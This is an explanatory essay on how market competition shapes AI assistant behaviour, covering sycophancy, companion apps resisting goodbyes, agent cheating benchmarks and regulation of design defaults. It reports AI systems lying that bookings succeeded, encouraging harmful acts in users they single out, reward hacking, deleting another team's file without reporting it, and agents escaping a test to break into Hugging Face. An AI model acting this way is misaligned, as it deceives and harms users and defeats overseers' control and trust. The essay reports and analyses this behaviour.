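The experiment by Williams and colleagues shows how much worse the results can be when users reward bad behavior. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, on positive and negative ratings from a language model playing the users.

In one setting, users asked the assistant to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool failed. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant admitted this, so it learned to lie that the booking had worked or to talk them out of the trip. In another setting, people told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rated it well for agreeing, so it learned to encourage them. These behaviors appeared within a few rounds of training.

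Even when only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognize those users and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. An A/B test on such a model would look fine, because 98% of users would get good answers. Standard tests for sycophancy often missed the problem too. Adding safety training, or using another model to filter out bad conversations, helped in some settings but made the manipulation subtler in others.

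Vulnerable people were probably easier to recognize in the experiment than they would be in real life, because Williams and colleagues gave them profiles suggesting they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot. But real users confide a great deal in assistants, and memory features store some of what they say. The HH release has since shown that ratings from real users can also make a model more agreeable, though OpenAI has not reported that HH singled out vulnerable people.

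El and Zou added competition by showing 20 simulated people two versions of a sales pitch, campaign statement or social media post, then training the model on the version most of them preferred. They tested two small models and two training methods. Harmful content such as false claims became more common after training in nine out of ten comparisons.

Some of the relative increases are small in absolute terms. The share of one model's sales pitches that were misleading rose by 14%, but only from 2.3% to 2.6%. The largest increase was in false claims in the other model's social media posts, which rose from 1.7% to 4.8%.

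Training to win didn't always make the models less honest. The model with the 14% rise in misleading pitches wrote fewer false social media posts after training (5.5%, down from 7.8%) and still became more popular with the simulated audience. El and Zou also checked one result with real people, who preferred the trained model's product description to the original model's in 56% of 925 comparisons. The training made the descriptions more appealing, but the false claims may not have been the reason.

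### Do people go back to an assistant that takes their side?

Companies have a reason to make assistants flattering only if flattery brings people back. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it does in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined being in a conflict and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were in the wrong. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds of messages.

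People who were told they were right rated the replies 9% to 15% higher for quality and trusted the chatbot 6% to 9% more. They also rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. In the live chats, this difference was about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale.

The flattery also made people in the live chats 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received support. This matters for the argument about markets because some of the harm falls on the other person, who has no say in which chatbot the user chooses.

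But these results probably exaggerate how much people prefer flattery to an ordinary, balanced answer. According to the study's 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues told one chatbot in the live chats to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Many people would avoid an adviser who always condemned them, even if they didn't want one who always agreed. The researchers didn't include a neutral chatbot, partly because people often took neutral replies as support.

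This may explain why Conlon and Schwardmann didn't find the same preference when they made a chatbot flatter people more than usual. An assistant can lose users by being harsh or by overdoing the praise. If so, competition would push companies toward a moderately agreeable assistant rather than ever more flattery. The two experiments also covered different situations, and someone who wants sympathy after an argument may not want it when making a decision.

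Neither experiment followed people for weeks to see whether they came back. OpenAI's test of HH measured whether users actually returned, so it is important evidence even though no numbers were published. But HH differed from the other candidates in more than flattery, and its better memory or newer data could have brought some people back.

### When users try to say goodbye

Holding people longer is a separate behavior from flattering them, and some companion apps do it quite openly. These apps offer a friend or partner to talk to, and many earn money from ads, subscriptions or extras. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six of these apps responded when a user wanted to leave. They had a language model play the user 200 times on each app, each time exchanging four messages with the companion and then saying goodbye.

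| App | Replies that used emotional manipulation |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

Some companions made the user feel guilty for leaving, some ignored the goodbye, and some described physically holding the user back. The average was 37.4% excluding Flourish, a wellness app that had no ads and sold no extras. Its maker is a public benefit corporation, which is legally committed to more than profit.

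Flourish's result suggests that the business model matters, but one app isn't enough to prove it. The companies also may not have chosen all of this behavior. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to popular characters, and a character that someone wrote as a jealous lover may well object to a goodbye. Chai had the lowest rate among the other five apps, even though it had been training for retention since at least 2023.

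De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the tactics work. They had 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye. Participants could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 people saw one of the same replies from a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to a goodbye | Average time people stayed | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
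|---|---|---|
| An ordinary goodbye | 16 seconds | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Complains about not getting an answer | 55 seconds | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 70 |

(The wording of the ordinary goodbye differed slightly between the experiments.)

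Every tactic kept people in the conversation longer. People who got the "before you go" message stayed out of curiosity, while many of the others stayed to object or to be polite. Enjoyment did not explain the longer stays. In a sample of people who kept writing after one of the five manipulative replies, about three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

A company that cares about lifetime value has good reason to avoid the clingy and threatening replies, since less than a minute of extra chat isn't worth losing a customer. That reason doesn't apply to the "before you go" message, which held people longest without making them any more likely to want to quit. Competition could therefore get rid of the crude tactics and leave the one that users mind least. The message worked equally well after five and fifteen minutes of conversation, so it doesn't depend on a long relationship.

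There are limits to what this can do for a company. Only 12% to 23% of real conversations from the chatbot Cleverbot, Flourish and an earlier study included a goodbye. The participants in the first experiment were also paid to take part, and people's ratings of a fictional app may not predict whether they would delete a real one.

### Has this become normal across the industry?

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team between March and August 2025, and found that models from every developer agreed with users too readily. On average, the models endorsed what users had done 49% more often than people did. Even the least sycophantic model was far above the human rate, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. It describes someone who left their trash hanging on a tree because a park had no bins. People on Reddit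 explained that visitors were supposed to take their trash home, but GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

One of the study's results is weaker evidence of flattery than it looks. Cheng and colleagues collected 2,000 Reddit posts in which other users had decided that the poster was in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. But the models could only answer that the poster was or wasn't in the wrong, so a model that guessed at random would have sided with the poster about 50% of the time. The result shows that models often disagree with Reddit users, which could come from leniency, poor judgment or flattery.

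In another set of tests, the models also endorsed 47% of the harmful or irresponsible actions that users described. This figure counts only replies that clearly took a side, which were about a fifth of a typical model's replies. Cheng and colleagues found the same overall pattern when they counted the other replies in different ways. Models were also more supportive than people in response to ordinary requests for advice. Together, these results are fairly strong evidence that assistants in 2025 were more agreeable than human advisers, though the exact gap is uncertain.

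It is weaker evidence that competition for users caused the flattery. Seven of the 11 models were open-weight, so anyone can download and run them, and their makers don't necessarily see whether those users come back. Researchers also knew about the problem before assistants had a mass market. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that one researcher identified the risk in 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release. Training on the preferences of paid raters can also produce flattery, because raters like agreement too.

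Conlon and Schwardmann found that newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones, even though OpenAI's sales and marketing spending grew fivefold between 2024 and 2025. This suggests that competition is not making flattery steadily worse. It may still help keep flattery at its current level by making companies reluctant to flatter users much less than they are used to. OpenAI's difficulties after GPT-5 fit that explanation better than the idea that companies compete by adding more and more praise.

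Many companion apps resisted users' goodbyes, but the rates differed too much for this to be called standard, with 59% on PolyBuzz and zero on Flourish. De Freitas and colleagues didn't test general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, which more often end an answer by offering to do something else. The closest thing to evidence about those offers is users' complaints. Some users quoted in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* thought ChatGPT ended answers with "Would you like me to..." to increase engagement. One person with health anxiety wrote that these offers made their spirals worse. The same question can be useful to someone who wants the next step, so counting how often assistants ask it wouldn't measure how often they manipulate people.

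### Users who object and users who want more

The people in that study had many other complaints about flattery. The study covers 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025, which the researchers found by searching ChatGPT's largest Reddit forum for words related to sycophancy. Some people tested ChatGPT by proposing deliberately bad business ideas, and others gave the same prompt to Claude or Gemini and reported that those assistants criticized work ChatGPT had praised. About 9.5% of the discussion expressed serious concerns, including that ChatGPT would validate harmful thoughts. These people were unusually interested in the subject, so the figure doesn't measure how common such worries are among users in general.

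Complaints can also change a company's behavior faster than losing users does. OpenAI withdrew HH after a weekend of public criticism, long before it could have known whether people were leaving for good. Its own test had suggested that people would come back more often with HH. The criticism worked partly because the flattery was so obvious that anyone could post a screenshot of it. GG, which was less blatant, remained the default for months.

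But other people in the Reddit discussions wanted the affirmation, especially those dealing with trauma, mental health problems or isolation. Anderson and colleagues observe that users complain both when an assistant affirms them too much and when it turns cold. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledged that a single default couldn't suit all of the 500 million people using ChatGPT each week in April 2025. Letting people pick a personality may keep both groups, but the company still decides how much flattery people get if they never change the default.

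## Can a safety-conscious assistant win the market?

A company that makes its assistant less flattering by default may lose people who want affirmation, so it needs enough customers who will pay for something else. Anthropic is the best-known test case because it presents itself as careful and sells no ads. It has done extremely well by revenue, but ChatGPT still has far more users. Both measures matter because revenue keeps a company in business and design norms depend on what most people are used to.

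### The evidence for yes

Anthropic's revenue was $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.163 billion a year earlier. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) attributes this to subscriptions and metered use of its models, with nothing from advertising. Second-quarter revenue was $11.555 billion, or about $46 billion a year, not far below the $50 billion a year that OpenAI was making by the autumn with several times as many users. Anthropic also made an operating profit of $974 million that quarter, so an assistant without ads can be profitable.

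Anthropic has used its refusal to show ads in Claude to attract users. During the Super Bowl in February 2026, it ran commercials that made fun of ads in chatbots. Analysts at the bank BNP Paribas estimated that Claude's daily users rose by 11% after the game, compared with 2.7% for ChatGPT, which also advertised. But two months earlier, ChatGPT had roughly 150 times as many daily mobile users as Claude. If that ratio still held, ChatGPT gained over 30 times as many daily users.

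Later that month, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. Sensor Tower estimated that the number of Americans uninstalling the ChatGPT app nearly quadrupled the next day. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store.

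Claude also has the highest share of paying users among the assistants Sensor Tower tracks, at 13%.

### What were the buyers paying for?

None of this shows that people chose Claude because it was safer. Anthropic has presented itself as a safety company since its founding in 2021, but its revenue was only $41 million in 2023, before rising to $386 million in 2024 and $4.585 billion in 2025. Its reputation for safety hardly changed in those two years, so it can't by itself explain why revenue grew more than a hundredfold. Over the same period, Claude got better at writing software, and programmers and their employers are among the customers who pay most.

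Safety may still have helped. A coding agent that falsely reports that a test passed is less safe and less useful, so a business that pays for reliability is also paying for some kinds of safety. That may be one reason developers on OpenRouter kept choosing Claude over a cheaper Gemini model with a better coding score.

The 13% figure depends on who uses Claude as well as on how much they like it. Suppose 100 programmers use an assistant and 13 of them pay. If 200 people join who only want the occasional recipe and don't pay, the share of paying users falls to about 4%, close to ChatGPT's, even though nobody has become less willing to pay.

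The Pentagon dispute is better evidence that a company's principles can win users, but the increase in uninstalls was probably small compared with ChatGPT's user base. If one user in 1,000 normally deletes the app on a given day, a fourfold increase makes it four in 1,000. OpenAI's total active users stayed about flat. The dispute was also about what a government may do with AI, and many people had strong feelings about that government. OpenAI maintained that its contract had similar limits, so people may have been reacting to politics and timing more than to any difference in safety, and those who deleted ChatGPT that weekend might still have preferred an assistant that flattered them.

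### Can Anthropic keep refusing ads?

Anthropic's ownership makes it easier for the company to turn down revenue. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against those of the people it affects and a stated public purpose. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect most of the board. The founders will control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, so outside shareholders can't easily force the company to sell ads. However, the duty to balance interests doesn't prohibit ads, and the trustees and founders could change their minds.

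Anthropic also depends on companies that sell ads. Rijo notes that Google and Amazon, which run two of the world's largest advertising businesses, own stakes in Anthropic, supply its computing and resell its models. Anthropic owes those two companies and Microsoft at least $269 billion for computing over the coming years. It will have to keep growing to pay for this, which could make a large new source of revenue more tempting.

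### Most people use something else

EMARKETER forecast that 5.4% of American internet users would use Claude in 2026, compared with 36.6% for ChatGPT. With almost seven times as many American users, ChatGPT would have far more influence over what people expect from an assistant. Anthropic could prosper for years by selling to programmers and businesses without changing those expectations.

A careful company may also struggle to expand beyond the customers who already pay, because a competitor that earns more from each casual user over time can outbid it for new ones.

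### Did putting engagement first work better?

Products built to hold attention haven't taken over the market either. In July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI added animated companion characters to its Grok assistant. The best known was Ani, a flirtatious anime girl with an affection score that rose as people chatted with her. A high score unlocked more revealing clothes.

Grok's iPhone downloads rose by about 40% on the day the companions appeared, but its revenue rose by only about 9%, according to estimates from the app-tracking firm Appfigures. A few days earlier, the release of a more capable model, Grok 4, had more than quadrupled daily revenue. These figures cover single days, so they can't show whether the companions kept people subscribed. But by the end of May 2026, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude had more than 84% of the market by Sensor Tower's count, so Grok and all other assistants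 together had less than 16%.

Character.AI was more successful at holding attention. It had about 20 million monthly users in 2025, and the average user spent more than an hour a day chatting with its characters. Several families sued the company, including the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had killed himself. Character.AI introduced a separate model and parental controls for teenagers, and in November 2025 it banned people under 18 from open-ended chats.

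The company's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, told TechCrunch that the earlier restrictions had already driven away much of its teenage audience and that the ban would probably drive away more. The company could withstand the loss because fewer than 10% of its users gave an age under 18, though some teenagers presumably lied.

The ban was meant to keep teenagers out of those chats, so a company that judged it by its effect on use would have called it a failure. Teenagers could also move to another app. De Freitas and colleagues found manipulative replies to goodbyes about twice as often on PolyBuzz and Talkie as on Character.AI. A company that shows restraint may therefore lose more users than it protects.

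### Quality that buyers can't see

Even people who want a careful assistant may not be able to identify one. In "The Market for 'Lemons'" (1970), the economist George Akerlof explained how this can ruin a market, taking used cars as his example. ("Lemon" is American slang for a bad car.) The seller knows whether a car is good, but the buyer doesn't.

Suppose a careful AI agent costs its maker $80 a month to provide and is worth $100 to a business, while a careless one costs $30 and is worth $40. If buyers could tell them apart, both could sell at a profit. If they can't, and half the agents are careful, a buyer will pay no more than the average value of $70. The careful agent's maker then loses at least $10 on every sale, so it leaves the market or makes its agent less careful, even though businesses would pay enough to cover the cost of a careful agent if they could identify one. Once buyers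 realize that only careless agents are left, they pay at most $40.

*When Life Gives You AI* applies this idea to AI systems in a 2026 user study. Participants choose among good and bad systems, and a bad one can match a good one on one aspect of quality while falling short on another. The study varies how much information participants get about each system. When they get none, they have to learn by using the systems repeatedly. In the underlying theory, full disclosure solves the problem because people can pick the good systems.

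Learning from experience can be harder with an AI agent than with a car, because a breakdown is obvious but a business may never discover that an agent faked part of its work. Asking the agent may not help. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and that all five cheated and most wouldn't admit it when asked.

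A careful company can try to show that it is careful by doing something a careless one would find too expensive. Giving up government work is a fairly convincing signal, at least about the uses in dispute. Refusing ads is less convincing, because it costs little for any company, careful or not, that earns its money from businesses.

### Cheating by AI agents

Independent tests are another remedy. On December 1, 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched a public record of how models behave on 17 safety tests. One test measures reward hacking, or finding a shortcut that satisfies the scoring system without properly doing the job. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

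The table compares market shares from Sensor Tower with results from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Company | Share of assistant users, May 2026 | How often its agents cheated |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 46.4% | GPT-6.2 Astra 0.8%, GPT-6.2 Sol 1.1% |
| Google | 27.7% | Gemini 4 Neon 8.0%, Gemini 4 Hydrogen 18.6%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8% |
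| Anthropic | About 10.3% | Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, both 4.1% |
| xAI | Part of the remaining 15.6% | Grok 4.7 50.9% |

Neither reputation nor popularity reliably predicts these results. Anthropic has the strongest reputation for safety, but OpenAI's best model cheated about a fifth as often as Anthropic's. The most popular company did best, but the second most popular made both a fairly honest model and the worst one in the table. Someone who trusts "Gemini" may get very different behavior depending on the version.

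The small differences near the top don't mean much. Each score is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one and never in the others would score 4%. Claude's 4.1% could come almost entirely from a single weakness. The gap between 4% and 50% is much harder to explain this way.

A low score also doesn't rule out a serious incident. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

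A model that rarely cheats could still flatter people. Gray Swan tests sycophancy and dark patterns (designs that manipulate users) separately from cheating. Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 17.0% for sycophancy and 30.7% for dark patterns, so the same model can look much better or worse depending on the test.

The tracker didn't exist in May, so customers couldn't have used it to choose an assistant then. OpenAI and Anthropic, which made the seven models that cheated least, must have had other reasons to reduce cheating. One likely reason is that both sell agents to businesses, which lose money when an agent doesn't do its job.

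### When rivals' biases cancel out

Competition might serve people even if no company shares their interests. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, a paper that first appeared in 2025, prove that this can happen when companies want different things. Some weighted average of the companies' goals must come close to the user's own, apart from a constant. In symbols,

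|*w*₁*U*₁(*a*, *y*) + … + *w*ₖ*U*ₖ(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*)| ≤ *ε* for every *a* and *y*.

Here *a* is the user's action and *y* is the true situation, which the user doesn't fully know. The user's payoff is *u*, and the payoffs of the *k* companies are *U*₁ to *U*ₖ. The weights *w* can't be negative and add up to 1, *c* is any constant, and *ε* is the largest error. Mathematicians call the set of all such averages the convex hull. For two companies, the convex hull is the straight line between their goals, and the user's goals must lie close to that line after adjusting for the constant.

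In one version of the model, each company commits to how its assistant will behave. The user then works out which assistant would serve them best and uses only that one. Collina and colleagues show that in every equilibrium, meaning no company would gain by changing its own assistant, the user does at most 2*ε* worse than with an assistant that fully shared their goals.

Suppose a doctor has to choose between drugs A and B, each of which is right for half of patients. The right drug is worth 10 to the doctor and the wrong one is worth 0. Each drug's maker supplies an assistant that knows which drug is right. The makers care about patients too, but each gains an extra 12 whenever the doctor prescribes its own drug.

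| Right drug | Drug prescribed | Doctor | Maker of A | Maker of B | Makers' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 10 | 22 | 10 | 16 |
| A | B | 0 | 0 | 12 | 6 |
| B | A | 0 | 12 | 0 | 6 |
| B | B | 10 | 10 | 22 | 16 |

The makers' average payoff is always 6 more than the doctor's, so the condition holds exactly, with weights of one half, *c* = −6 and *ε* = 0.

If A's maker had the only assistant, it would recommend A every time. It would then average (22 + 12) ÷ 2 = 17, compared with (22 + 10) ÷ 2 = 16 for honest advice. The doctor, with no other information, would average 5 instead of 10.

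Suppose both makers offer assistants that push their own drugs, and the doctor uses the one from A's maker. B's maker then averages (10 + 0) ÷ 2 = 5. If B's maker makes its assistant honest, the doctor switches to it, and B's maker averages 16. A's maker can't win the doctor back with biased advice.

The same reasoning rules out every other bad equilibrium. If the doctor averages less than 10, the makers average less than 16, so at least one maker gets less than 16. That maker would win over the doctor and earn 16 by offering honest advice instead.

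### How realistic is the condition?

Collina and colleagues tested the condition by giving an AI model 100 differently worded instructions to judge ethical scenarios or rate films, then looking for the weighted combination of its answers that best matched a target. For the films, the target was people's average ratings, and the best combination had about 75% less error than the best single instruction. For the ethical scenarios, where another version of the model stood in for a person, the error fell by about 52%. The weights matter, because a simple average did worse on films than the best single instruction.

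Averaging across companies can cancel out random mistakes, but not a motive that every company shares. Suppose a user would gain 10 by ending a conversation and nothing by continuing, but every company gets an extra 12 if the conversation continues. Every weighted average includes that same 12. The best choice of *c* still leaves an error of 6, so the theorem guarantees only that the user does at most 12 worse than the ideal of 10. This gives no protection, because continuing the conversation leaves the user only 10 worse off. If all the leading companies came to depend on ads priced by view, competition might not stop them from prolonging conversations.

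A company with the opposite motive could help, such as one that charges a flat subscription and saves money when people finish sooner. In the theorem, a company's weight doesn't depend on its market share, so even a small company could make a large difference. But the theorem assumes that companies care what the user does even when the user has chosen a rival. That makes sense for a drug maker, which profits from a prescription whoever gave the advice, but not for a subscription company, which saves nothing when someone ends a conversation with a rival's assistant.

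The user in this model also has to know how each assistant behaves and choose the best one, which Akerlof's buyers can't do. Users who prefer flattering answers would make the problem worse, because a company could win them by pleasing them instead of helping them.

Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation*, study what happens when companies exaggerate and users can check only what they have tried. Their companies are platforms that recommend products, but assistants face a similar problem. Suppose a user's current platform is worth 0.5 per use. Nine others appear, one worth 1 and the rest worth nothing, and all ten claim to be worth 1. A user who starts by believing these claims and corrects them only through experience will average at most 0.3 over the first five uses, less than the 0.5 from staying with the current platform. Keeping a record of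 which platforms exaggerate helps eventually, but the number of tries needed grows with the number of platforms.

### Does it help if assistants treat people differently?

People also want different things from an assistant. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to many users. A similar condition protects every user if companies can offer each one a different assistant, but that protection can fail completely if everyone gets the same assistant.

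Their example has two companies and two users, Ana and Ben, who need the same information. In a version with simpler numbers, the first company gains 1 if Ana gets the right answer and 2 if Ben gives up. The second company gains 1 if Ben gets the right answer and 2 if Ana gives up. If neither assistant reveals anything, both users give up and each company gets 2. A company that revealed the answer would have to reveal it to both users and would get only 1, so neither assistant reveals it.

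With personalized assistants, the first company can gain by telling only Ana the answer, and the second by telling only Ben. As a result of this competition, both users get the answer, which makes them better off, and each company ends up with 1 instead of 2.

Collina and colleagues also show that a new user can make a shared assistant worse for the people already using it, because a company that was happy to inform them may stop if it would rather keep the newcomer uninformed. A company that spends heavily to bring in a different kind of user may therefore change what its assistant does for everyone. Personalization prevents this in their model.

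But personalization also made the assistants in Williams and colleagues' experiment dangerous, since they learned to encourage harmful behavior only in the users who rewarded it. The two results differ because Collina and colleagues' users choose what is best for them, unlike the most vulnerable users in Williams and colleagues' experiment. Personalization may therefore harm people who can't judge an assistant well, even though it helps those who can.

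### Businesses and consumers

Businesses come closer to the well-informed users in these models. A company can identify a careful assistant by giving three candidates the same 50 jobs, counting the failures and checking the records of what each one did. It also has a reason to choose a careful assistant, because it pays for the damage if an agent deletes the wrong file.

Someone choosing an assistant for personal advice usually has much less information. They can judge its tone within minutes, but may never find out whether its advice was good.

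| Behavior | Who is likely to notice? | Who bears most of the harm? | Will customers pay for restraint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating on a business's tasks | The business, if it checks | The business | Often |
| Flattering someone about a personal decision | The user, sometimes | The user and people close to them | Sometimes |
| Misleading a business's customers | The business | Its customers | Not if deception raises sales |
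| Helping someone plan an attack | Almost nobody except the attacker | Strangers | Rarely |

(The answers are rough judgments.)

Business buyers therefore don't favor every kind of safety. A shop may want an honest agent to do its accounts but a less honest one to write its sales pitches, and the models in El and Zou's experiment learned to write such pitches. Businesses also have little direct reason to pay for safeguards against attacks on strangers, unless the law or their reputation gives them one.

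Companies often use the same underlying model in their business and consumer products, so the behavior businesses pay for can still reach everyone else. If training makes a model less likely to fake its work for a bank, a student who uses that model for free may benefit too. Tone is easier to vary between groups of users, so a company could sell a blunt assistant to businesses and give a flattering one to people who use it for free.

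## What has undone a design default once it had spread?

Customers' choices alone may never make the free version of an assistant less flattering. Companies, regulators and courts have all tried to change defaults that hundreds of millions of people already had. The quickest changes came from companies that controlled the product or the device it ran on.

| Who acted | What changed | How long it took | Position in December 2026 |
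|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, on tracking between apps | Apps must ask first | 10 months from announcement | In force since April 2021 |
| The EU, on Google search on Android phones | New phones ask people to choose a search engine | 20 months from the ruling | In force, with little effect on Google's share |
| The EU, on TikTok's feed | Nothing yet | Almost three years so far | Preliminary findings only |
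| US states, on Facebook and Instagram | Time limits and other defaults for teenagers | About three years | Meta has until late February 2027 |
| OpenAI, on GPT-4o | A less flattering model replaced it | A day to remove, six months to retire for good | Gone from ChatGPT |

Apple's Safari, which reversed the cookie default for its own users, also belongs with the quick cases.

### Apple's tracking prompt

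Until 2021, iPhone apps could read a number that identified the phone, and ad companies used it to link a person's activity across apps. People could turn this off in the settings, but most didn't. On April 26, 2021, Apple began requiring apps to ask permission first. *Did Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?* (Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a shift from opt-out to opt-in.

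Most people refused to let apps track them. The analytics company Adjust found that 16% agreed in May 2021 and 25% the following year, according to IAPP's *Apple's ATT opt-in rates at 25% overall*. More recent figures from AppsFlyer, which sells advertising measurement, are about twice as high, at just under 51% in France and 47% in Germany in 2025, according to IT Brief UK.

People may have become more willing to agree to tracking, but the two companies may also be counting differently. iPhone owners can block all apps from asking to track them. Suppose 40 out of 100 owners have done so, and 30 of the other 60 agree to tracking. The opt-in rate is then 50% among people who saw the prompt but 30% among all owners.

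The change hurt advertisers and the companies that sold them ads. In February 2022, Meta estimated that the change would reduce its revenue that year by about $10 billion. Online shops that relied heavily on Meta's ads also lost sales compared with shops that didn't. But the industry adapted. According to AppsFlyer, spending on iPhone ads grew by 26% from 2023 to 2024, compared with 10% on Android, where Apple's rule doesn't apply.

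The wording of a prompt affects how people answer it, and Apple's prompt for its own ads differs from the one it requires other companies to show. Baviskar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) showed the two versions to 11,000 adults in the US and the UK. The version for other companies reduced the proportion who agreed to share data by 12.4 percentage points. France's competition authority fined Apple €150 million in 2025 over how it had introduced the requirement. A gatekeeper can undo a default quickly, but it will choose the defaults that suit its own business.

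Apple would find it harder to change an assistant's manner in the same way. It can make an app show a prompt because the app has to go through the phone's software to track anyone. A flattering reply comes from the AI company's own servers, and the phone can't distinguish it from any other text. Apple could write App Store rules about flattery, but it would then have to judge conversations it doesn't see, and people could still open the assistant's website.

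### Choice screens

A choice screen asks people to pick a product instead of giving them one automatically. The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, first got Microsoft to show one for web browsers in 2010. Microsoft then left it out of a Windows update, and about 15 million people who were supposed to see it over the next 14 months missed it. The Commission fined Microsoft €561 million for this in 2013.

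In 2020, following the Commission's 2018 ruling against Google, new Android phones in Europe began to offer a choice of search engines. The economists Francesco Decarolis, Muxin Li and Filippo Paternollo estimated that the choice screen cut Google's share by only about one percentage point, close to the 1.3 points that Allcott and colleagues' model predicts Bing would gain from a similar screen in America. Google lost much more in Russia, where a choice screen appeared in 2017. Russians already knew Yandex, a strong local search engine, while most Europeans had no obvious alternative in mind.

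Since March 2024, the EU has also required choice screens for browsers on iPhones. Some small browsers reported large gains, and the Cypriot company Aloha told Reuters that its EU users had increased by 250% that month. But growth of 250% would only raise a browser's market share from 0.1% to 0.35%.

Another weakness of a choice screen for assistants is that it would let people choose a company rather than a behavior. If all the listed assistants are about equally flattering, people can't use the screen to choose a franker one.

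### The EU's case against TikTok

The European Commission is now trying to change a design directly. In February 2024, it opened formal proceedings against TikTok under the Digital Services Act, which makes large platforms assess and reduce the risks they create. Two years later, it preliminarily found that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalized recommendations broke the law.

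The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) says TikTok ignored signs of compulsive use, such as how long children spent on the app at night. The Commission thought people could too easily dismiss TikTok's existing tools for limiting screen time. It wants TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks and change how it recommends videos.

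TikTok called these findings "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). The maximum fine is 6% of annual worldwide turnover, so the amount depends on whose turnover is counted. The European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026) put TikTok's turnover at over €30 billion, which would make the maximum about €1.8 billion. Stokel-Walker applied the limit to TikTok's owner, ByteDance, which reportedly hoped for turnover of up to $186 billion, which would make the maximum about $11 billion.

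In November 2026, the Commission added a preliminary finding about "rabbit holes", in which the feed shows a person more and more videos about a subject such as sadness or body image. TikTok still has to respond to it and need not change the app until the Commission reaches a final decision.

Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, blames the slow pace on how the law works. Platforms write their own risk assessments, and regulators must then prove them inadequate without having set clear standards beforehand. Dittmer, whose article draws on Amnesty International's research into TikTok, wants binding design rules and would require companies to show that they comply.

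### American juries and the Meta settlement

In the United States, lawsuits have forced more change than legislation. Section 230, a federal law, protects internet companies from most claims over what their users post, so a 20-year-old woman who sued Meta and YouTube in Los Angeles challenged the design of their products, including autoplay. In March 2026, the jury found that both companies' negligence was a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment. The judge refused to order a new trial, and both companies appealed in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

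A second trial of this kind in Los Angeles won't produce a verdict because all the defendants have settled. Snap, which owns Snapchat, settled last, reaching deals with two plaintiffs during jury selection in November, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*.

New Mexico won $375 million from Meta in a separate jury trial in March. In August, a judge added $567 million and ordered design changes, including a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18, or about three hours a day. Meta plans to appeal. The order has no deadline and covers only children in that state, according to Huamani and Schuettler (2026) in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*.

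The settlement that Meta reached with 51 attorneys general on August 26 will affect far more people. It ended a case that California and other states had brought in 2023, eight days after the trial began. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists what Meta has to do for users under 18:

- limit them to two hours a day and lock them out from midnight to 6am, unless a parent lifts the limits
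- silence notifications at night and during school hours
- hide the number of likes
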